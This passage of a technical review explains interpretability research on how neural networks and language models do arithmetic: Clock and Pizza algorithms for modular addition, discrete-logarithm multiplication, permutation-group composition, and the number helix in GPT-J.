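This overlap is the basis for their result that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. With m random frequencies of equal weight, the right answer scores m. If m is greater than the natural logarithm of the modulus, an approximate calculation gives at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores more than 0.15m lower. For a modulus of 113, the logarithm is 4.7, which fits the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network.

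McCracken and colleagues support the theory with a broad set of experiments. They replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. They also trained 5,000 networks on addition modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, and found that networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. This is probably their best evidence for a link with the Chinese remainder theorem, although they note that a network often learned just one such frequency alongside others that fit no exact coset.

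The theory also covers networks that the earlier comparison had left out. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had clearly circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The embeddings of the rest formed lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues found that these shapes come from plotting a wave of one frequency against a wave of another. The waves were the same as in the circular networks.

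Other parts of the argument are weaker. An approximate coset can be so large that any wave-like neuron responds to one. In the example with modulus 67, the neuron responds positively to 33 of the 67 numbers. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about cosets, so the substantive finding is that neurons follow waves, which earlier work had largely established. The logarithmic growth also does not show that the Clock and the Pizza are the same, because the calculation applies to any method that adds up cosines of a + b − c, however the network produces them.

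### The shape of the representations

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim more specifically that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention pass the same kind of representation to the MLP layer. They find that this representation fills a disc in both cases, relying on a theorem about which inputs each neuron responds to most strongly. If each neuron responds to a and b with waves that peak at the same number, the inputs to the layer form the disc of the Pizza algorithm. If the two peaks are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps a and b separate.

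To see which case occurs, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most strongly. With either kind of attention, most of these pairs had a close to b, as the disc requires. The pairs were widely scattered only in networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026), which also gave networks the operands side by side, reports the usual Fourier computation and no sign of the Pizza under any learning rule that led to grokking.

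The two kinds of attention did not give identical results, however. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetry for every combination of a, b and c, the typical values for the two groups remained well separated, but neither this measure nor distance irrelevance could always distinguish the groups. In an appendix, they report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry an extra wave that depends directly on a + b, and they describe attention there as a weak nonlinearity. Attention therefore seems to do a little of the multiplying, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that both designs implement the same algorithm. A shorter account by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, is easier to defend. It reports Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both designs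 and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the scores.

### When two algorithms count as one

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph that programmers can write with different data structures. They accept that the Clock and the Pizza may be very different circuits, but use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole network. Zhong and colleagues use it to mean the steps that combine two points on one circle, so both groups could be right about the same network.

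A description can also be too general to be informative. At one point McCracken and colleagues place their shared solution at what Marr called the computational level, where all networks that add correctly are the same, whatever their method. The approximate remainder theorem is more specific, since it rules out column addition and a memorised table, but it leaves out how the network gets from a and b to a + b, which was the original question.

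Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that sameness always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that definitions without one lead to absurd results. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test a method for detecting equivalence, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks that followed each procedure. Four of the procedures sorted the list and two counted its entries. The sorting procedures were distinct, with an average similarity of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they were much closer to each other than to the counting procedures, where the average was 0.01.

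The Clock and the Pizza probably have a similar relationship. Both use circles at several frequencies and often produce nearly the same final scores, but they combine the two operands differently. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need. The difference matters for predicting errors. If damage leaves a network with only one working circle, the Pizza will fail on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on that circle, and the Clock will not.

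## Modular multiplication and the combining of permutations

Rotating angles suits addition because successive rotations add up. Relabelling the numbers turns multiplication modulo a prime into addition, and some networks appear to learn this relabelling. No relabelling can turn combining permutations (rearrangements of a list) into addition, and researchers have disagreed about how networks combine them.

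### Multiplying by adding logarithms

The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Every number from 1 to 6 appears once in the cycle, and the exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm to base 3.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The product 2 × 4 mod 7 can be found by adding the two factors' logarithms, which are also 2 and 4, to get 6. The exponents repeat every six steps, so 6 counts as 0, and the number with logarithm 0 is 1. Multiplying directly gives 8, which is also 1 mod 7. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabeled, except that zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment. Every prime modulus has at least one base that works like this.

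In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) used discrete logarithms to write down weights for a two-layer network that multiplies modulo a prime p. They also trained such a network with p = 97. When they ordered its weights by discrete logarithm, the neurons' weights followed regular waves.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, looked for the same pattern in a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, using the design and training settings of Nanda and colleagues' addition network. Leaving out zero gives 12,544 pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It memorised these by about epoch 500, generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, and reached 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs. Nguyen then applied the Fourier transform twice, first with the numbers in their usual order and then in the order of their discrete logarithms to base 3.

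| Measure | Usual order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the embeddings | 0 | 4 |
| Concentration of the frequencies (0 = even, 1 = fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

According to Nguyen, earlier studies had found that multiplication networks use all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly algorithm than the one for addition. The networks appear to use all frequencies when the numbers are kept in their usual order instead of being sorted by logarithm. Modulo 113, the logarithms of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 12, 1, 24 and 83, so a smooth wave in the logarithm jumps about in the usual order, and the Fourier transform spreads it over every frequency. Nguyen counts Doshi and colleagues among those who used the usual order, but their paper describes reordering the weights by logarithm. The sparse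 pattern was therefore new only for transformers.

Nguyen reports the same pattern for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. At 113, the pattern appeared in about 80% of the random seeds tried. Since both columns of the table describe the same weights, the contrast is strong evidence that this network encodes logarithms. It is less certain how the network adds them. Nguyen concludes that it uses the Clock algorithm, but did no ablations and did not check the coefficients of the trigonometric identities, so the network could be using something closer to the Pizza algorithm.

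The four key frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56, allow a test of Nguyen's account. The logarithms of n and 113 − n always differ by 56, which is a whole number of turns on the circles for frequencies 2, 8 and 56. Only the circle for frequency 47 separates the two numbers. If the account is right, a network without that frequency should be unable to choose between 16 and 97, for example.

Doshi and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training succeeds on any modular formula of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), where h, g₁ and g₂ are functions of one number. Multiplication has this form, with logarithms for g₁ and g₂. In their experiments, networks did clearly better on formulas of this form than on others.

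### Shuffling three cards

Three cards are in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB. The result depends on the order of the swaps, unlike the sum of two numbers, which is the same in either order.

Three cards can be shuffled in six ways, including the one that changes nothing, and doing any two of these shuffles in succession has the same effect as doing one of the six. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of combining rule a group, provided every element can be undone. The numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 are another group. Most of the research on permutations uses five cards, which have 120 shuffles and 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles. The network receives arbitrary labels for two shuffles and must output the label of the single shuffle that has the same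 effect as doing both in order.

A shuffle can also be written as a matrix, a square table of numbers. For three cards, the columns stand for A, B and C, and each row has a 1 in the column of the card that ends up in that position:

- Swap the first two: (0 1 0), (1 0 0), (0 0 1)
- Swap the last two: (1 0 0), (0 0 1), (0 1 0)
- The first swap followed by the second: (0 1 0), (0 0 1), (1 0 0)

The third matrix puts B first, C second and A third. It also equals the second matrix times the first.

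### The case for matrices

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. A representation that cannot be split into smaller ones is called irreducible. The five-card shuffles have seven irreducible representations, and the two that matter most here are the sign and the standard representation. The sign is 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The standard representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices, which come from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices by removing the one direction that no shuffle changes.

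Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine elements of any finite group in three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into their matrices.
2. The hidden layer multiplies the two matrices.
3. For each candidate c, the output weights multiply the result by the inverse of c's matrix and add up the entries on the diagonal. This sum, the trace, is largest when c is the right answer.

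For modular addition, the matrices are rotations whose entries are sines and cosines, and the procedure reduces to the Clock algorithm. For permutation matrices, the trace is the number of cards that c puts in the same position as the right answer. If the right answer is BCA, then BCA scores 3, BAC, ACB and CBA each score 1, and ABC and CAB score 0. The standard representation gives the same scores minus 1. With five cards, the closest wrong answers have three cards in the right place and differ from the right answer by one swap. The sign representation gives these wrong answers −1, so it complements the standard representation well.

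Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 40% of the pairs of five-card permutations and analysed one network in detail. The standard and sign scores explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits. Its embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible directions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the neurons, 119 were used for the standard representation, 7 were used for the sign and 2 never fired.

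The product matrix explained only 11% of the variation in the standard neurons, and the separate matrices for a and b explained most of the rest. But removing the product matrix raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than guessing (about 4.8), while removing the other parts made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues found similar evidence in networks of two designs trained on seven groups, although the representations varied from run to run. They worked out explicitly how neurons do the multiplication only for representations that consist of a single number, such as the sign.

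### The case for cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups and cosets, which can be illustrated with three cards.

Two of the six shuffles leave A in first place, giving ABC and ACB. Combining these two in any way produces one of them again, so they form a subgroup. Following each with a swap of the first two cards gives BAC and CAB, the two orders with A in second place, which form a coset of the subgroup. The cosets are "A first", "A second" and "A third", and every shuffle belongs to exactly one. Making the swap before the other shuffles, instead of after them, gives BAC and BCA, the two orders that start with B. Cosets of this second type group the shuffles by which card comes first.

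Two such facts are enough to tell whether A ends up first after two shuffles: where the first shuffle moves A, and where the second shuffle takes the card it puts first. If the two positions are the same, A ends up first.

Stander and colleagues describe neurons that make this comparison by cancellation. With five cards, a neuron might give the possible positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other. If the positions match, the values add up to 0 and the neuron outputs 0. Some mismatches give negative sums, which ReLU also turns into 0, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron has a positive output, A is not first, and the output weights raise the scores of orders with A somewhere else. Together, the tests for all 25 combinations of a card and a position identify the answer.

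The evidence came from 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-card networks and fell to 98% and 99% in the other two. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing the signs of both left it at 100%, as the cancellation account predicts. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what a pair computes with ReLU, also left accuracy at 100% and made the loss much smaller.

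They also looked for the matrices and matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described, but found evidence of them only for the sign.

### How both accounts could fit the same networks

The permutation matrix resolves much of the conflict. Its entry for A in the first row is 1 if A is first and 0 otherwise, so it records whether the shuffle belongs to the coset "A first". The 25 entries of a five-card matrix correspond to the 25 cosets. A network that detects all of these cosets therefore contains the whole matrix for the answer, spread over its neurons. Researchers can recover this matrix whether or not the network multiplies matrices.

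The output scores do not show which account is right either. Stander and colleagues argue that the network counts the cosets that a candidate answer shares with the right answer. For these cosets, the count equals the number of cards that the two answers put in the same position, which is also the trace of the matrix. Coset counting would therefore produce the same output scores that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence that the network uses matrices.

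The coset and matrix accounts differ in general. The group of permutations of five cards has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, and a pattern that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations. Yet each neuron uses only one, which Stander and colleagues could not explain. The matrix account does not explain why neurons take only a few distinct values.

The experiment with absolute values is weaker evidence for cosets than it appears, because the network that added modulo 23 also kept perfect accuracy after the same replacement. Addition modulo a prime has no exact cosets apart from single numbers and the whole set. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using cosets and got broadly similar results, reported in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*.

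### A combined explanation

Wu and colleagues concluded that both groups had found real properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons together compute the answer. Their own explanation is easiest to picture with three cards, where the irreducible 2 × 2 matrices permute the corners of an equilateral triangle. For five cards, the standard representation permutes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

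In this account, a picks out one corner, p, and b picks out another, q. Each neuron computes

ReLU(v · (p − q)),

where v is a fixed direction that turns corners into numbers. The neuron is silent when the two corners coincide, as in Stander and colleagues' cancellation. It takes only a few values because there are only a few corners, which accounts for the cosets. It keeps to one representation because that representation's matrices move the corners. A full circuit has a neuron for every pair of corners, and its total score is highest for the right answer.

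This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard five-card representation much more often than the other one that uses 4 × 4 matrices. The standard one needs only 5 points and so 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every pair. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of 100 five-card networks, and the program took on average about a third as long as trying every pair. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, though they caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. The first program also failed on about half the networks, in many of which v differed between neurons or some pairs of corners were missing. The combined account is well supported for about half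 the networks and incomplete for the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) still cites matrices and cosets as alternatives.

Later work has strengthened the claim about representations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. The proof covers networks that square their inputs and train on every pair, and it approximates the loss by assuming small logits. It does not show that the neurons must use a finite set of corners, so it does not explain the cosets.

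*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) combines both ideas in one prediction. If an ablation removes every representation that can tell all 120 shuffles apart, the sign remains, which can narrow the answer only to the coset of 60 even shuffles or the coset of 60 odd ones. On four random splits, the ablated networks correctly answered between 144 and 167 of 8,640 test questions, close to the one in 60 expected from guessing within the correct coset.

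It is still hard to predict which representations a network will learn, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers find out only after training it. Chughtai and colleagues never saw the largest five-card representation in 50 runs, but larger representations were more common in He and colleagues' four-card experiments. Differences in training methods may explain the discrepancy.

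## How language models add with a number helix

Features with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit of a sum, so a language model that adds ordinary numbers also needs some measure of size. Models trained on general text seem to combine both kinds of information. The most detailed account of how they do this describes each number as a point on a helix.

### Rough size and last digits in GPT-2

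Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. They fine-tuned it, or trained the finished model further, on the single task of adding two numbers from 0 to 260. The questions were worded in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93." Afterwards the model got 99.74% of new sums right.

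They followed a sum through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output table to the vector at an earlier layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. They also applied the table to the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. For 15 + 93, many layers raised the scores of all numbers close to 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2 or 10. For example, MLP layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and attention layer 40 raised the scores of numbers ending in 8.

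A Fourier transform of these scores gave some long waves, with periods of up to 520, and strong short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The five largest waves for 15 + 93 add up to a curve that peaks at 108. The long waves are imprecise. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 520, the model got about 97% of the sums wrong, although its answers formed a bell curve around the right one. When they kept only the wave of period 2, its answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time.

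They also filtered out all the long waves (periods above about 10) or all the short ones, from one type of layer or from both:

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The model's errors are consistent with this. Without long waves in the MLP layers, it was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

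Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and that attention layers mainly do modular addition. The evidence is strong for the MLP layers' role but weaker for attention's. Filtering short waves from both types of layer did far more damage than filtering them from attention alone, so the MLP layers must also supply some of the remainders. Earlier MLP layers may also have computed some of the remainders that attention layers output.

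Training on general text made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL only on the sums, starting from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy. It had no strong short waves, and its wrong answers were all within 2 of the right ones. GPT-2-small, a much smaller model, reached only 53.95% from random weights. But when they gave it the pre-trained model's number embeddings and kept these fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings from general text were therefore enough for the other layers to learn exact addition.

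The short waves do not seem to require fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues found them at the same periods in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which they prompted with four worked examples. When GPT-J made a mistake, its answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases. The same was true of every mistake by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but outside researchers cannot inspect those models' activations to look for the waves, and a code based on decimal digits would also produce such errors.

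### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that language models represent numbers digit by digit. When they gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer. A model that treated numbers as positions on a scale should instead miss mostly by small amounts.

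They then trained a probe for each digit, which maps the model's vector to one of ten positions on a circle. Together, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases rarely exceeded 20%, and a single probe that mapped the whole value to one of 2,000 positions on a circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The result is more surprising for Llama, which receives every number up to 999 as one token, than for Mistral, which receives numbers digit by digit.

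To check whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva turned the point for one digit by half a circle, which should add 5 to that digit and wrap round at 10. For example, turning the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer "375 + 0 =" with 325. The model gave the exact intended number 10% of the time for the tens digit and 15% for the units and hundreds digits. About half the answers were close to the target. A similar change along a straight line representing the number's size worked less than 1% of the time. The circles evidently affect the answer, but the low rate of exact answers suggests that the model also stores the number in some other form, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

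The digit circle for the units is identical to the circle of period 10. The digit circle for the tens puts 30 to 39 at one point and 40 to 49 at another, 36 degrees further on. On the circle of period 100, each number is 3.6 degrees past the one before, so 39 and 40 are neighbours. A probe could read the tens digit from either circle, because the numbers from 30 to 39 fill their own tenth of the period-100 circle. The success of the digit probes therefore does not show which code the model has.

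To add 36 and 59, a model with digit circles would add the tens digits to get 8, but would still need to carry a 1 from the units. Angles on the period-100 circle already include the units, so adding them requires no carry.

### The formula for the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction in the prompt. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J because its MLP layers have a simpler design.

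They began with GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360 after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these vectors had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and at many longer periods. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Along the main direction, the numbers from 0 to 99 lay almost in order on a straight line, with a sudden jump at 100.

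A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The distance along the spring gives the number's size, and the position round the coil gives its remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a generalised helix, in which four circles share one line:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

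Here h(a) is the model's vector for the number a, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J. B(a) has nine entries that depend only on a. For 36, they are 36, 1, 0, 0.31, 0.95, −0.81, −0.59, −0.64 and 0.77. The table C gives each of the nine entries its own direction in the model's vector space. The researchers fitted C separately for each layer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the four periods partly from evidence and partly by assumption. GPT-J's vectors contain many long periods, and they chose 100 because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but disappeared with 361. They regard this sensitivity as a limitation of the Fourier analysis and rely on later experiments to show that the model uses period 2.

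### 36 + 59 on the helix

The straight line and the four circles represent the sum as follows, with the angles on each circle wrapped at 360 degrees:

| Number | Line | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 129.6° |
| 59 | 59 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 212.4° |
| Sum | 95 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 342° |

On the period-10 circle, each step from one number to the next is 36 degrees. The angles for 36 and 59 add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is five steps from zero, so the answer ends in 5. On the period-100 circle, where each step is 3.6 degrees, the angles add up to 342 degrees, or 95 steps. The number 195 lies at the same point on this circle, but even an imprecise position on the straight line is enough to distinguish 95 from 195.

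The period-10 circle can correct a small misreading of the period-100 circle. If the misreading were more than 18 degrees, or five steps, the result would be 85 or 105 instead of 95.

GPT-J's errors are consistent with this. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Forgetting to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 also gives an answer that is 10 too low, 85, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether such errors were more common when the units added up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference, which is evidence against a carrying error. They suspect that the model builds the sum correctly and makes the mistake when it converts the sum into scores for candidate answers. These scores repeat most strongly every 10 numbers, so answers that are off by 10 also score highly. The scores also tend to fall slightly as the candidate answers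 get larger, which would explain why more of the errors are too low.

The researchers tested how well a model could add using only positions on the straight line, without the circles. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors and used it to do the sums. The line fitted extremely well, with an R² of 0.997 (1 is a perfect fit), but this method got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The method often fails because small deviations from the line are enough to turn 95 into 94 or 96.

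### From the operands to the answer in GPT-J

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, GPT-J calculates 36 + 59 in four stages:

1. The vectors at the tokens for 36 and 59 contain the helix for each number.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the prompt.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for 95.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

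The evidence for the second stage comes from patching attention heads. GPT-J has 448 of them, but 20 were enough to reproduce 83.9% of their combined effect. Eleven of the 20 copy the operands. Five others, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the finished sum from earlier MLP layers and pass it to the output. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, they could account for some of the remainders that Zhou and colleagues found in its attention layers. The last four heads do some of both jobs and may help to build the sum.

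Eleven of the 28 MLP layers account for 95% of the effect of all the MLP layers. From layer 14 to layer 18, their outputs match the helix for the sum more and more closely, and they affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the match gets worse and the layers affect the scores more directly. The researchers therefore divide the work into building the sum and reading it out.

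They also looked at individual neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to complete 80% of the prompts when the researchers replaced the activity of the others with its average. They fitted a formula to the input of each of these neurons, before the neuron applies its nonlinear function:

- a straight-line term for each of a, b and a + b
- a wave of each of the four periods for each of a, b and a + b

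With the fitted values in place of the real inputs to those neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. The formula therefore describes most of what these neurons respond to, but other methods could account for the missing quarter. In layers 14 to 18 the neurons depended mainly on waves in a and b, and in later layers mainly on waves in a + b.

### Testing the formula by patching

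To test the helix for the operands, the researchers patched the vector that the formula predicts for a into a sum with a different first number, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. They compared the helix with GPT-J's full vector for a and with two other nine-part descriptions: the first nine PCA components, and a polynomial with powers of a up to a⁹. The table gives the largest effect at any layer, for addition and for five other tasks:

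| Task | Full vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the full vector, compared with 73% for PCA. The four circles without the line scored 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect. The helix still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. It had no effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting, which suggests that the formula cannot fit an arbitrary arrangement. Removing the helix from the vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J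 uses the helix to represent the numbers it adds.

The helix works less well on other tasks. It did worse than PCA on three tasks, and for division by 5 it did no better than the polynomial. It also fell short on finding x in x − a = 0, where the answer is just a, so difficult arithmetic cannot explain that result. GPT-J's vectors must contain information about numbers that the helix formula leaves out.

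### How the two helices combine

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole procedure the Clock algorithm, and consider the helix for a + b at the last token compelling evidence for it. But they could not isolate the step in which layers 14 to 18 combine the two operands. They suppose that the model uses the Clock's trigonometric identities there, but say they do not know whether it does.

The evidence from GPT-J does not rule out something closer to the Pizza algorithm. Any method that adds correctly on circles could end with the helix for a + b. The Pizza algorithm also needs neurons whose inputs are sums of waves in a and b, because it starts by averaging two points. The experiments are much stronger evidence that GPT-J adds on circles than that it does so by multiplying sines and cosines.

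The results for Llama-3.1-8B are weaker. The helix describes its operands well, but the helix for the sum fits the last token's vectors less closely than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think language models probably combine several algorithms, and that Llama may rely more on algorithms other than the helix one because its MLP layers have gates. In a gated layer, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, which gives the model a more direct way to form products.

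Feucht and colleagues later explained part of how Llama adds. They found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in its vectors for sums, and identified a small group of neurons in layer 18 that combine the operands. They could also change the model's answer by moving its vector to a different point on the circles with these periods, but only by making the circles ten times their natural size. This suggests that other information in the vector also influences the answer.

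### Evidence from other models

All four researchers behind the GPT-2 study also worked on a 2026 paper by Fu and colleagues, which criticises that study and others for inferring modular structure from Fourier peaks. They now consider this inference unreliable. The filtering experiments still support the theory, because they changed the model's answers in the way it predicted. Fu and colleagues also found that probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The circles are therefore common, though a successful probe does not show that each of these models uses them to add.

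In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, but random words showed no such agreement. They also trained probes designed to read a code made of sine waves. In most of the layers and models they tested, these probes identified more than 90% of the numbers in ordinary text.

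Probes that Štefánik and colleagues trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only arithmetic prompts, so it is uncertain how well their fitted helix would describe numbers in a recipe or a medical note. The new probes could also read the result of an addition accurately at earlier layers than the logit lens suggested. Štefánik and colleagues take this as evidence against Zhou and colleagues' idea that the model gradually refines a rough answer. Some of the apparent refinement may come from the logit lens, which works best near the end of a model. But Štefánik and colleagues also describe errors that shrink from layer to layer, so the disagreement may be mostly about how early the precise answer appears.

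The researchers also tried to correct wrong answers in multiplication and division by moving the model's vector towards the wave pattern for the right answer. In the best cases, this fixed 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The experiment shows that the waves can influence the output, but the researchers had to know the right answer in advance.

### Size, digits and carrying

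Other studies question how important the circles are. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the logarithm of a number explains 55% to 63% of the variation in how similarly models represent different numbers, while the number of digits explains only 8% to 15%. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. Similarly, the distance between GPT-J's number vectors grows more slowly than the difference between the numbers. The helix's straight line is therefore probably a simplification.

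This challenge to the circles has two weaknesses. First, 36 and 59 have the same number of digits, so digit count doesn't test for periodic patterns, and the study planned to look for those only if smooth curves fitted poorly. Second, a feature can account for much of the variation without playing a large role in the calculation. In GPT-J, the helix had more effect on addition than the directions of greatest variation, which PCA captures.

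The more direct rival is the idea that models add digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looked for neurons specific to one digit position in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, and concluded that the models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. The units circuit could be the period-10 circle. The two accounts differ on the tens, because a separate tens circuit needs information about whether the units produced a carry. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites both the digit circuits and the helix as findings about how models do arithmetic, so researchers have not settled on one account.

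Carrying is easier to find when a model writes its answer one digit at a time. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of several long numbers and plotted the model's vectors as it produced each digit. The vectors formed a cluster for each digit from 0 to 9, and within a cluster they separated by the carry into that column. Errors were common between clusters. This is closer to the school method than anything in GPT-J's two-digit sums, although a two-dimensional plot alone cannot show that the model uses the carry.

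Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only numbers and answers that fit in a single token. They note that Gemma-2-9B, which splits every number into digits, must need further steps to assemble a helix. Even in GPT-J, the jump at 100 suggests that three-digit numbers are represented differently, so the formula for 0 to 99 may not extend to them.

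## Dates and line lengths

Language models also need arithmetic for tasks that are not written as sums. To say which month comes six months after August, a model has to add and start again at January when it passes December. To decide whether a word fits on a line, it has to compare the word's length with the space left. Researchers have traced both calculations in models trained on general text.

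### Weekdays and months on circles

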